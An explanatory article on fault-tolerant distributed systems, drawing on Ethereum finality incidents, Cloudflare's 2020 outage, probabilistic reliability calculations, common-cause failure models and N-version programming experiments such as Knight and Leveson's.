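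Ethereum has an emergency mechanism, the inactivity leak, for when finality stalls. After more than four epochs without finality, the protocol begins to reduce the deposits of validators that are not voting, and the penalties grow with the square of the time elapsed. Suppose validators holding 40 of 100 units of stake go silent. The validators holding the other 60 cannot finalize anything until the leak reduces the silent stake to 30 units. The active validators then hold 60 of the remaining 90 units, or two thirds, and finality can resume. The leak applies whatever the reason for a validator's absence, so if the network itself split for long enough, each side would count the other as absent and reduce its stake until both could finalize conflicting chains.

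The leak started during the second stall. Its penalties did "work in Mainnet", as Offchain Labs lists among its lessons, but they did not end the stall. They came to an estimated 28 ETH out of roughly 18 million at stake, far too little to change who held two thirds of the stake. Finality returned because the nodes caught up by themselves.

Ethereum Foundation engineers later reproduced the failure on a private network. They matched the main network's number of validators and deposits, and added Lighthouse nodes modified to vote for old blocks. Participation collapsed as it had in May, and recovered after the engineers installed corrected versions of Prysm and Teku. These results strongly support the diagnosis. Prysm's developers still introduced a similar flaw in 2025, and it ran on test networks for a month without being triggered.

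### February 2025: a supermajority endorses an invalid block

Holesky was a public test network on which Ethereum's developers and large operators rehearsed upgrades. On 24 February 2025 they activated the Pectra upgrade, which required execution clients to have the address of the contract that receives validators' deposits. This address is different on every Ethereum network. Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup* (2025) reports that three of the five client teams (Geth, Nethermind and Besu) had not set the correct address for Holesky. When somebody made a deposit, nodes running these clients accepted a block that Erigon and Reth nodes correctly rejected.

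Most validators relied on one of the three faulty clients, so a supermajority voted for the invalid block. Using a minority consensus client did not protect validators from this. ChainSafe's *Lodestar Holesky Rescue Retrospective* recounts that the Lodestar team, whose consensus client had a small share, had paired all its Holesky validators with Geth, so they followed the wrong majority.

Developers found the cause in about an hour and released corrected clients within two and a half hours. By then the invalid chain had a justified checkpoint. Seri-Levi explains in *The Pectra Holesky Incident* that consensus clients ignore any block that does not descend from the latest justified checkpoint they know of, so nodes with the corrected software still could not join the valid chain. Developers had to add commands that made nodes reject the specific invalid block.

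Validators that had already voted for the invalid chain also risked being slashed if they switched chains, because switching could mean signing conflicting votes. Their software kept records of past votes to prevent such conflicts. Three days after the split, only about 10% of the stake was on the valid chain.

The long stall also strained the healthy nodes. They normally delete old data once a checkpoint is final. Without finality, the disk space a Lighthouse node used for recent data grew from about 20 gigabytes to more than a terabyte. Other nodes kept requesting unfinalized blocks, and answering these requests used so much memory that Lighthouse nodes crashed, so the original error kept causing new crash faults among nodes that had been on the right side.

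Developers asked operators to switch off their protection against conflicting votes and vote for the valid chain together on 28 February, knowing that this would get many of them slashed. Offchain Labs' *Testnet postmortems* records that the attempt reached only 53% participation. *Sepolia Pectra Fork*, a set of notes on the developers' discussions, puts participation at 64% early on 10 March. Participation passed two thirds later that day, two weeks after the split.

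The valid chain was finalized partly through luck, because the programs that search for conflicting votes could not keep up and many validators that should have been slashed stayed in long enough to help finalize it. Even so, the network slashed about 56,000 validators, and around a million joined the queue to leave. According to *Holesky and Hoodi Testnet Updates* (Beiko, 2025), removing them all would have taken about a year, so developers launched a replacement network, Hoodi, for testing the full life of a validator.

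The same rescue probably would not work on the main network. One participant in the developers' call argued that owners of real money would never accept the slashing of most of the stake, and that people would consider Ethereum dead after three weeks without finality. Holesky's tokens had no value, so the operators' willingness to sacrifice them is weak evidence of what they would do with real deposits.

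### Silence and wrong votes

| Incident | Stake voting for the valid chain | Time without finality | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 75% at the lowest | none | restarting Prysm with another setting |
| 11 May 2023 | 41% at the lowest | about 25 minutes | nodes caught up unaided |
| 12 May 2023 | 31% at the lowest | about an hour | nodes caught up unaided |
| Holesky, February 2025 | about 10% after three days | two weeks | coordinated voting, with many validators slashed |

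The one-third threshold separates the first row from the rest. The remaining votes were enough to form a quorum when a quarter were missing, but not when 59% were.

The two-thirds threshold matters only for nodes that vote. On 12 May, more than two thirds of the stake was missing, yet nothing invalid became final, because absent validators cannot form a quorum. When they returned, they could resume voting because they had cast no bad votes. On Holesky, a similar majority voted for an invalid chain and gave it a justified checkpoint. The rules against abandoning such a checkpoint and against voting twice, which normally protect the chain, then made the mistake harder to correct.

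Recovering from a stall depends mostly on repairing nodes, while recovering after a supermajority has voted wrongly also requires people to agree to disregard those votes. Developers fixed the Holesky software before the first night ended, but coordinating independent operators took the remaining two weeks.

### Cloudflare, 2020: a node that was neither up nor down

A system can also fail with very few faults if its protocol handles that kind of fault badly. Cloudflare, which runs a large content delivery network, had such an outage on 2 November 2020. Lianza and Snook's *A Byzantine failure in the real world* traces it to a network switch that kept running but stopped forwarding some of its traffic. If the switch had failed completely, the switch paired with it would have taken over.

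One of the servers behind the switch belonged to a three-node cluster running etcd, which uses Raft. Node 1 lost contact with the leader, node 3, but could still reach node 2, and nodes 2 and 3 could reach each other. Node 1 kept calling elections and voting for itself, while node 2 kept voting for node 3. Raft accepts no new data during an election, so the cluster became read-only. If node 1 had crashed, the other two would have formed a majority and continued accepting writes.

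The switch recovered after six minutes, but Cloudflare's outage lasted six hours and 33 minutes. While etcd was read-only, two database clusters could not report that their main copies were healthy, so an automatic system promoted a standby copy in each. A defect in that system then required every other copy to be rebuilt from scratch. One of the clusters checked logins, and its new main copy could not handle the load alone. At the worst point, a quarter of requests to Cloudflare's API failed, and its dashboard ran up to 80 times slower than normal.

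Lianza and Snook first called the fault Byzantine because the nodes disagreed about which of them were reachable. In a postscript, they report a correction from other specialists that "omission fault" is the better description, since no node sent false information. The distinction matters to anyone considering a Byzantine-tolerant system in response, because a better crash-tolerant protocol could have handled the fault. The bounds of Dwork and colleagues show that three nodes are enough to tolerate one omission fault. However, a bound of 2f + 1 shows only that some protocol can work with that many nodes, so a buyer still has to check whether a particular product uses such a protocol.

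Similar failures have occurred outside Cloudflare. *An Analysis of Network-Partitioning Failures in Cloud Systems* (Alquraan, Takruri and colleagues, 2018) examined 136 failures caused by network partitions in 25 widely used systems and found that most had catastrophic effects such as data loss. It covers only partitions that led to failures, so it cannot show how often a system survives one.

### Counting faults by their cause

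A single trigger (a type of vote, a missing setting or a switch) caused each of these incidents, rather than a coincidence of unrelated faults. An assessor who multiplied the failure rates of individual nodes would have rated every incident as practically impossible, so estimates need the common-cause models discussed later.

A more useful check is to list everything that nodes share, including programs, settings, network equipment and automatic responses. For each item, the assessor adds up the votes that depend on it and compares the total with the share of votes whose loss would stall the system and the share that can form a quorum alone.

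On Ethereum, the consensus client Lighthouse fails the first comparison. Estimates of its share vary because a widely used method of identifying clients stopped working in 2025:

| Estimate | Lighthouse's share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| *Client diversity*, October 2025 | 43% | validators, classified by their blocks |
| Data Always, December 2025 | 45% | slots seen by one relay in which validators used only Lighthouse |
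| Offchain Labs, December 2025 | over 56% | the network, from public monitoring data |
| Ethernodes, June 2026 | 55% | nodes, whatever their stake |

*A Consensus Layer Client Diversity Snapshot* (Data Always, 2025) gives the relay figure, and Ethernodes' *Ethereum Mainnet Statistics* gives the most recent count. Every estimate is well above one third, so a Lighthouse bug like Prysm's would probably stop finality. It is less clear whether Lighthouse could finalize an invalid chain by itself. Data Always gives an upper limit of 69%, but that includes every validator that might use Lighthouse alongside other clients, and many of those vote only when several clients agree.

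No single execution client is near a two-thirds supermajority. According to Ethernodes, Geth runs on about 40% of nodes and Nethermind on 27%. Together they have two thirds, and Besu brings the total to 78%. If the same three teams repeated the Holesky mistake, they could therefore produce an invalid supermajority on the main network. Keeping each client below a third protects against a bug in one team's code, but much less against an error that several teams make while following the same upgrade plan.

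The effect of a client bug depends on how the client fails as well as on its share of validators. In February 2026 the company Octane Security announced that its AI had found a bug in Nethermind that could have stopped 38% of validators from producing their own blocks, as ForkLog's *AI Audit Uncovers Critical Bug in Ethereum Client* reports. Developers fixed it before anyone exploited it. Although 38% is more than a third, the bug would not necessarily have stopped finality, because validators that cannot produce a block may still be able to vote.

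Some operators split a single validator across several machines so that one failure cannot stop it. Data Always examined recent slots from such validators and found only one consensus client visible in 38% of the slots that the relay could observe. These operators were protected against a broken machine, but quite possibly not against a bug like the one in Prysm, because their machines may all have run the same client.

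## Estimating the chance of too many faults when they are independent

Each of those incidents had a single cause, but nodes also fail independently, and occasionally too many fail at once. The chance of this is fairly easy to calculate, and the result shows how much extra nodes, better hardware or faster repairs would help. The fault bound contains no probabilities, so *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) leaves this calculation to reliability theory, the study of how likely a system is to keep working.

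### The calculation

Start by choosing a period, such as a month, and estimating the probability p that a given node is faulty during it. If nodes fail independently and all have the same p, the probability that more than f of the n nodes are faulty is

Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k), summed over k from f + 1 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k nodes out of n. This sum is the tail of the binomial distribution.

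Suppose each of the four door servers has a 1% chance of becoming faulty in a given month, and the administrators repair servers only at the end of the month. The chance that none is faulty is 0.99⁴, or 0.960596. The chance that exactly one is faulty is 4 × 0.01 × 0.99³, or 0.038812. These add up to 0.999408, which leaves 0.000592 for two or more. The system therefore has about a 0.059% chance of exceeding its bound each month, which works out to about once in 140 years.

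When p is small, the first term of the sum is close to the total. Four servers can tolerate one fault and contain six pairs, so with p = 0.01 the chance of exceeding the bound is about 6 × 0.01², or 0.06%. Seven nodes can tolerate two faults and contain 35 sets of three, so the chance is roughly 35 × 0.01³; the exact figure is 0.0034%. For ten nodes, which can tolerate three faults, it is 0.0002%. Each additional three nodes makes exceeding the bound about 17 times less likely.

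Larger systems are not always better, though:

| Chance that each node is faulty | 4 nodes (f = 1) | 7 nodes (f = 2) | 10 nodes (f = 3) | 100 nodes (f = 33) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.059% | 0.0034% | 0.0002% | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁰% |
| 20% | 18% | 15% | 12% | 0.07% |
| 30% | 34.8% | 35.3% | 35.0% | 22% |
| 40% | 52% | 58% | 62% | 91% |

In a large system, the fraction of nodes that are faulty is usually close to p. Adding enough nodes therefore makes too many faults very unlikely if p is below one third, and almost certain if p is above it. In the row for 30%, the probability fluctuates at first because small systems tolerate faults in less than a third of their nodes, such as one in four (25%) or two in seven (29%). For crash faults, where the bound is 2f + 1, the threshold for p is one half.

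Adding nodes without raising f increases the chance of more than f faults. A fifth door server leaves f at one but adds another machine that can break, so the chance of two or more faults rises from 0.059% to 0.098%.

No real system of 100 nodes is as reliable as the table implies. The number in the first row is so small that if such a system fails, the cause is almost certainly something other than independent faults occurring together by chance.

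### Separate figures for safety and liveness

A single exceedance probability hides the difference between a wrong result and a halt. Frank and colleagues calculated the two separately. They went through every combination of working and failed nodes, checked whether the protocol would be safe and whether it would be live, and added up the probabilities. For Castro and Liskov's protocol, with a 1% chance that each node is faulty, their results amount to these chances of failure:

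| Nodes | Quorum | Safety fails | Liveness fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.059% | 0.059% |
| 5 | 4 | 0.0010% | 0.098% |
| 7 | 5 | 0.0034% | 0.0034% |
| 8 | 6 | 0.00007% | 0.005% |

The five-node system is about 60 times safer than the four-node one and only 1.7 times as likely to stall. It is also more than three times safer than the seven-node system, which costs 40% more. Both the five- and seven-node systems can lose safety once three nodes send false messages, but there are 35 possible sets of three nodes among seven and only ten among five. The seven-node system is the better choice for avoiding outages, since it is 29 times less likely to stall than the five-node system.

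A weakness of the table is that both columns use the same 1%, which treats every fault as potentially Byzantine. Most faults are crashes, which threaten only liveness. With the rates that Frank and colleagues quote elsewhere in the paper, and assuming both are annual, a designer would use 4% for liveness and 0.01% for safety. Without repairs for a year, four nodes would then have a 0.9% chance of stalling and about a six in 100 million chance of losing safety.

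Even that safety figure is pessimistic, since two nodes sending false messages do damage only if those messages are consistent with each other. In the NASA tutorial *Techniques for Modeling the Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, Butler and Johnson (1995) make the same pessimistic assumption about flight computers. They count two faulty computers out of three as a system failure, although the two might never produce errors at the same moment or in the same part of memory. A less pessimistic model would need the probability that two faults defeat the vote, which would be hard to measure and would depend on the software running at the time. They consider a model with unmeasurable parameters useless.

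For Raft, Frank and colleagues give one combined percentage for safety and liveness. The chances of failure are roughly:

| Nodes | p = 1% | p = 2% | p = 4% | p = 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.12% | 0.47% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.008% | 0.06% | 0.45% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.0005% | 0.008% | 0.12% |
| 9 | 0.000001% | 0.00004% | 0.001% | 0.03% |

Nine nodes that each fail 8% of the time are as reliable as a cluster of three that each fail 1% of the time. If each of the less reliable nodes costs a tenth as much, the larger cluster costs about a third as much as the smaller one.

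The three-node Raft cluster has a 0.03% chance that two or more nodes are down and the cluster stops. Frank and colleagues describe it as "only 99.97% safe and live", but the percentage measures only liveness, since by their theorem crashes do not affect Raft's safety.

Raft's safety depends on every node being benign, meaning either correct or merely crashed. *XFT* (2015) had already calculated that if each node is benign with probability b, a crash-tolerant protocol with n nodes is guaranteed to be consistent with probability bⁿ. With b at 99.99%, that is 99.97% for three nodes and 99.91% for nine. The nine cheap nodes therefore match the three good ones on liveness but are about three times as likely to include a corrupt node, or more if cheap hardware miscalculates more often.

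*XFT* expresses its results in "nines", so 99.97% is three nines. In one of its examples, a node has a 0.01% chance of lying and a 0.09% chance of having crashed. Three crash-tolerant nodes reach three nines of consistency, and four Byzantine-tolerant nodes reach seven. XPaxos, the protocol the paper introduces, reaches five nines with three nodes, provided each node also has a 99.9% chance of communicating on time. XPaxos stays consistent with one lying node if the other two are working and can reach each other promptly.

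### Nodes that differ

Real nodes do not all have the same fault probability p. In the slides for their talk, Frank and colleagues list two Seagate disk models with annual failure rates of 0% and 5.95% in the same quarter. They also show annual disk failure rates of 2.1% at 15°C and 5% to 7% at about 32°C.

The calculation needs only a small change. Start with no nodes and add them one at a time, updating the probability of each possible number of faults. When node j joins, with fault probability p_j, the chance of k faults becomes

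P_new(k) = (1 − p_j) P_old(k) + p_j P_old(k − 1).

If three door servers have a p of 1% and the fourth has a p of 5%, the chance of two or more faults is 0.18%, three times the chance when all four have a p of 1%. Using the average p of 2% for all four gives 0.23%, a cautious overestimate in this case.

Knowing which nodes are reliable helps only if the protocol uses that information. Frank and colleagues consider seven Raft nodes that each have an 8% chance of failing. Replacing three of them with nodes that have a 1% chance cuts the risk of losing a majority from 0.12% to about 0.01%. But Raft might still store a decision only on the four less reliable nodes. They calculate that requiring every quorum to include a more reliable node would raise the chance that stored data survives to 99.994%.

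Fault rates also change with time, which weakens the case for nine cheap nodes. Frank and colleagues suggest spot instances, machines that cloud companies rent out cheaply but can take back at short notice. Their slides list eviction rates below 5% from 4 p.m. to 4 a.m. and of 60% from 4 a.m. to noon. If each machine had an independent 60% chance of eviction one morning and nobody replaced it, nine nodes would lose their majority 73% of the time and three nodes 65% of the time. When p is above one half, the larger cluster is more likely to lose its majority, and an estimate based on the daily average eviction rate would not show this morning risk.

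### Repair and the length of the period

The choice of period matters as much as the number of nodes. Butler and Johnson model three computers that vote on every result, each failing on average once in 10,000 hours. With no repairs, their model gives:

| Running time | One computer fails | Two or more of three fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 0.1% | 0.0003% |
| 1,000 hours | 9.5% | 2.5% |
| 10,000 hours | 63% | 69% |

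On a ten-hour flight, voting among three computers makes failure over 300 times less likely than it would be with one. After 10,000 hours without maintenance, the three-computer system is more likely to have failed than a single computer, because each computer's chance of failure has passed one half.

Most servers run for years, so their reliability depends on repair. Chang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Performance and Reliability Analysis for Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, model nodes that fail at a rate θ and return to work at a rate μ, with every repair starting at once. If ρ is θ/μ, the long-run share of time with at most f nodes down is

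Σ C(n, k) ρ^k / (1 + ρ)^n, summed over k from 0 to f.

This is the binomial formula again, with p equal to θ/(θ + μ), the share of time that a single node is down. A door server that runs for 99 days on average and then takes a day to repair has a p of 1%. The system of four therefore exceeds its bound 0.059% of the time, or about five hours a year.

Many operators would rather know how long the system will last before it first exceeds the bound. With all four servers working, the first fault arrives after about 25 days on average. The repair then races against a second fault among the remaining three servers. The second fault wins about 3% of the time, so on average it takes 34 of these races for the system to exceed its bound. In general the mean time for four nodes is

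(μ + 7θ) / 12θ²,

which comes to 874 days here, or 2.4 years. If nobody repaired anything it would be 58 days, which is less than the 99 days that a single server lasts on average. The advantage of replication in this example comes entirely from repairing the first fault before the second one arrives.

The formula also helps in deciding whether to spend money on faster repairs or on preventing faults. When repairs are fast, halving the repair time doubles the mean time to an excess, but halving the fault rate quadruples it. Butler and Johnson found the same pattern for a computer that removes its own faulty processors. Over much of the range they plotted, the chance of failure rose with the square of the fault rate and was inversely proportional to the speed of removal.

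These calculations assume that somebody notices each fault. A crash is obvious, but a server that sends false replies may go unnoticed for weeks. *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (2024) therefore measures recovery time from the moment an intruder takes over a node, rather than from the moment of discovery. In its system, a controller on each node uses alerts from an intrusion detector to decide when to restore that node, and a central controller changes the number of nodes. If door servers stayed faulty for an average of 30 days instead of one, the mean time until too many were faulty would fall from 874 days to 85. Restoring every server on a schedule, as Castro and Liskov do, limits this delay without requiring anyone to detect the intruder.

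### How well anyone knows p

An error in p produces a larger error in the result. The chance of exceeding the bound is roughly proportional to p^(f+1), so doubling p multiplies that chance by four in a three-node Raft cluster and by about 30 in a nine-node one. The largest systems therefore have the least reliable estimates, even though their estimated chance of exceeding the bound is the lowest.

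Data on rare faults seldom narrow p down much. Suppose the university has run its four door servers for five years without seeing one give a false reply. At the usual 95% confidence level, those 20 server-years are still compatible with any rate up to 14% a year. The chance that two or more servers turn bad within a year, if nobody repairs them, could therefore be anywhere from zero to almost 10%.

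It would be a mistake to deal with this by putting a best guess for p into the formula. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that p is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 9.1%. The average is 1%, but the average risk is much higher than the risk at 1%:

| Nodes | p known to be 1% | p uncertain, averaging 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.059% | 0.44% |
| 7 | 0.0034% | 0.20% |
| 10 | 0.0002% | 0.09% |

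Nearly all the risk in the right-hand column comes from the possibility that the nodes are much worse than expected. Going from four nodes to ten makes an excess about 300 times rarer if p is known, but only five times rarer if it is not. In this example the uncertainty about p matters more than anything the designer can do with extra machines. (It has this effect because a bad surprise about p applies to every node at once, much as a shared fault would.)

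The chance of too many faults also depends on the shape of the distribution. *Availability Evaluation of IoT Systems with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance for Mission-critical Applications* (2023) compared four distributions for the number of faulty servers in systems of 4 to 128 servers. When half the servers were faulty on average, the binomial distribution gave the lowest availability. A uniform distribution, in which every number of faults is equally likely, gave the highest because it left a greater chance that fewer than one third of the servers would be faulty.

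The value of p should also account for the network if messages can be lost or late, because an unreachable node can't contribute to a quorum. *XFT* multiplies the probability that a node is working by the probability that it is reachable. If both are 99.9%, the node is available 99.8% of the time. Including the network therefore doubles p in this example and makes a four-node system about four times as likely to stall. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Consensus Network*, also give every link its own chance of losing a message in each round of a protocol. In a Raft cluster with a leader and six followers, two of which had crashed, they found that losing 5% of messages greatly increased the delay before a decision.

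Frank and colleagues acknowledge that a live protocol can still miss an availability target if it recovers too slowly. An operator who has promised 99.99% uptime also needs to account for the time spent changing leaders and restoring nodes.

### Is the threshold model unhelpful?

Frank and colleagues conclude that the f-threshold model is "well-intended but ultimately unhelpful". Their best evidence is the five-node system, which has a safety advantage that f alone does not show.

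They add that exceeding a threshold does not always cause harm. If 100 nodes each have a 10% chance of failing, and the system stores every decision on ten of them, there is about an even chance that ten or more nodes fail, which in theory is enough to lose data. But the latest decision is lost only if all ten nodes that hold it fail, and the chance of that is one in ten billion. They therefore suggest protocols with much smaller quorums, which would overlap with high probability instead of always.

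That argument assumes that faults occur at random. An attacker who can find out which ten nodes hold the decision will target those ten, so the one-in-ten-billion figure no longer describes the risk. A worst-case bound covers this attacker as long as the total number of faults stays within f, and it requires no failure statistics. Statistics like those for disk failures mostly don't exist for hostile behaviour. Frank and colleagues suggest that organizations could use threat assessments to estimate the chance of an attack, but such an estimate is much closer to a guess than a disk's failure rate is. They also concede that nobody yet has a good way to model correlated failures.

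Schneider had already answered part of the complaint in 1990. He argued that stating f makes assumptions explicit and also separates what the architecture contributes from what good parts contribute. With statistics for the parts, one can then derive the system's failure probability from f. Frank and colleagues do essentially this. Their theorems give the number of faulty nodes each protocol can withstand, and they calculate their percentages by adding up the combinations that satisfy those conditions. Li and colleagues state explicitly that their reliability figures do not replace a proof that the protocol is correct.

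The word "unhelpful" is therefore too strong, although the criticism is fair when a vendor presents f as a measure of reliability. When hardware faults are random and well recorded, probabilities are the better guide to how many machines to buy and how large to make the quorums. If the main worry is an intruder, or if nobody can justify a figure for p, the designer should keep the worst-case bound and treat any probability as a rough check.

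## Correcting the estimate for faults with a shared cause

One bad update can break all four door servers on the same day. If each server has a 1% chance of a fault in a month, the binomial formula gives a one in 100 million chance that all four will fail that month. That figure is too low if the operator installs updates on all the servers at once.

Reliability engineers often correct for this with the beta-factor model, which divides each node's fault probability p into two parts. A share β of it belongs to an event that hits every node at once. The rest, (1 − β)p, belongs to faults that strike nodes independently. The chance that more than f of the n nodes are faulty is then

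βp + (1 − βp)B,

where B is the binomial sum with (1 − β)p in place of p.

Suppose a tenth of each server's 1% monthly chance of failure comes from a shared event. That event then has a 0.1% chance of happening each month, and if it does not happen, each server still has a 0.9% chance of failing by itself. For four servers, B is 0.048%, so the total is about 0.15%, two and a half times the independent estimate.

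| Nodes | All faults independent | 1% of p shared | 10% of p shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (f = 1) | 0.059% | 0.068% | 0.15% |
| 7 (f = 2) | 0.0034% | 0.013% | 0.10% |
| 10 (f = 3) | 0.0002% | 0.010% | 0.10% |

Going from four nodes to ten cuts the estimate that assumes independent faults about 300-fold. If a tenth of p is shared, the estimate falls only from 0.15% to 0.10%, and adding more nodes cannot take it below 0.1%, the chance of the shared event. A replicated system can therefore be at most 1/β times as reliable as a single node, or ten times when β is 10%. Reducing β to 1%, perhaps by updating one server at a time, would make a ten-node system about ten times less likely to exceed its bound, but would only roughly halve the risk for four nodes.

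Few operators can estimate β from their own records. Four servers that each have a 1% monthly chance of a fault produce about one fault every two years, so collecting 40 faults would take more than 80 years. If β were 10%, those 40 faults would probably include just one shared event, affecting all four servers. Assessors therefore have to take β from the records of many similar systems or judge it from what the nodes have in common.

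The model also assumes that a shared event hits every node or none, whereas the Ethereum bugs mostly hit nodes running particular clients. An assessor who has listed what the nodes share can account for partial events by adding up the probabilities of those that would disable more than f nodes. If two of the four door servers share a rack that has a 0.05% chance of losing power each month, the rack adds about 0.05 percentage points to the risk. Extra nodes help against small shared events like this one. Seven servers can tolerate two faults, so the same power failure would matter only if a third server were also faulty.

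### Why separately written programs fail together

Nodes that run the same program share its bugs. In N-version programming, several teams independently write a program to the same specification, and the system chooses a result by voting on the programs' outputs. Early advocates hoped that the programs would also fail independently.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, showed that this does not follow. They imagine the population of all programs that teams might write to a given specification, and let θ(x) be the proportion of them that fail on input x. Writing a program amounts to drawing one at random from this population, so the teams are as independent as anyone could wish. On any particular input x, two such programs both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

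P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the estimate if the programs fail independently. The second is the variance of difficulty across inputs, which is never negative and is zero only if every input is equally hard. When one program fails, the input was probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to have failed on it too.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%.

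That discrepancy is tiny, but it grows when failures are rare and concentrated on a few inputs. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example with five possible inputs. No program fails on the input that makes up 99% of use, but 60% of programs fail on one of the rare inputs and 70% fail on another. An average program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail 0.0034% of the time, but the correct figure is 0.37%, which is 110 times as high.

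For a voting system, the probability of exceeding the bound is the binomial sum with θ(x) in place of p, averaged over the inputs. Suppose each door server runs a program from a different team, and the average program gives a wrong answer on 0.1% of swipes. The risk depends heavily on how those errors are distributed:

| How programs fail | 4 servers, two or more wrong | 10 servers, four or more wrong |
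|---|---|---|
| 0.1% on every swipe | 0.0006% | 0.00000002% |
| 10% on one swipe in 100, never on the rest | 0.05% | 0.013% |
| 50% on one swipe in 500, never on the rest | 0.14% | 0.17% |

In the last row, adding servers makes the system more likely to exceed its bound, because more than a third of programs fail on the hard swipes. Adding servers has the same effect when p is above one third.

Eckhardt and Lee found the same effects for majority voting. In one of their calculations, the average program failed twice in 10,000 runs. If the versions had failed independently, five would have brought the system's failure probability below one in a billion, but with varying difficulty it took 17. In a second calculation, no number of versions could bring the probability below five in a million. In a third, seven versions were better than any larger number. Eckhardt and Lee had to invent the distributions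 of difficulty because nobody had measured one, so their results show that these effects are possible but not how common they are.

The beta-factor model is an extreme case of the same idea. Its shared event is like an input on which every program fails, and all other inputs are equally hard.

### Making the versions deliberately different

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all the teams draw from the same population of programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, consider teams that have to use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the probability that a program from method A and one from method B both fail is

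E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose half of all inputs involve dates and half involve names. Programs from method A fail on 2% of the dates and none of the names, while programs from method B fail on 2% of the names and none of the dates. Each program fails on 1% of all inputs, so independence would imply a joint failure once in 10,000 runs, but a program from A and a program from B never fail together.

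*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) reports that some pairs of faults in programs for a nuclear reactor's protection system almost never caused failures together. One program went wrong only by giving a 1 and the other only by giving a 0, so at least one of them was right.

This is a reason to prefer different methods, but it does not justify claiming higher reliability than independence would give. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to show in advance that the covariance for a real project will be negative. They also point out that if the second method is much worse than the first, two programs developed with the first may fail together less often than one developed with each.

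The results are also less encouraging for voting than for systems that need only one working channel, such as a reactor with several independent shutdown channels. For those systems, Littlewood and Miller proved that, other things being equal, designers should spread the available methods as evenly as possible over the channels. They found no such simple rule for two-out-of-three voting, and in some constructed examples three different methods do worse than one method used three times.

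Diversity also complicates replication, because two correct programs may give different answers. Bishop notes that a railway system that has to hold one of two trains could safely hold either. The versions must agree on every such decision, and the extra rules this requires limit how different they can be.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of independence in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether an imaginary anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other.

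Each student received 15 sample inputs with the correct answers and tested the program before submitting it. To enter the experiment, a program then had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program that had already undergone several million tests. They counted a failure for each input on which any of a program's 241 output values was wrong.

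Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 tests, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* calculates that about 127 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.5, and any value above 2.33 was enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

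The excess is far larger when more programs fail together. If the programs failed independently at the rates Knight and Leveson report, three or more would be expected to fail together in less than one of the million tests. This happened in 704 tests, and in two of them eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, but forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line. Knight and Leveson blame gaps in the students' understanding of geometry and numerical analysis, not the specification. The shared faults they had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher cannot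 explain them.

Two-out-of-three voting still helped. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated from the same data that it failed about 19 times less often than a single program, averaged over all possible trios. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold. Reliability also varied a lot between trios, and some were less reliable than some single programs.

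### The criticisms and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics said that classroom programmers had produced casual work with too little testing. Knight and Leveson replied that the 200 tests were only an entry requirement, and that the programs in their experiment failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They added that a participant with more than ten years of professional experience and a student with none had made faults that caused failures on the same inputs.

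Another objection was that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. The students' programs averaged 554 lines and the program the critics compared them with had 1,288, but both are small by industrial standards. Knight and Leveson also argued that their short specification left programmers more freedom than UCLA's 64-page one, which prescribed algorithms and data structures.

The critics also claimed that a UCLA experiment with better methods had reached a different result. That experiment found few identical faults, but Knight and Leveson pointed out that it never tested whether failures were independent. Different faults can make programs fail on the same input, so a low count of identical faults does not show that failures are independent. A later NASA experiment with 20 programs did test for independence and rejected it.

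One critic argued that a system fails only if most versions give the same wrong answer, not if they merely disagree. Knight and Leveson rejected this because a system that produces no result has failed to do its job. In the terms used for replicated systems, the critic counted only losses of safety, while Knight and Leveson also counted losses of liveness.

Bishop raises a better objection, about the size of the effect. The launch problem combines many conditions with "or", so an error in one condition stays hidden whenever another condition is true. Otherwise unrelated errors in different programs therefore tend to become visible on the same inputs. Bishop estimates that this could make joint failures 10 to 100 times as frequent as under independence, so the launch problem may be close to a worst case.

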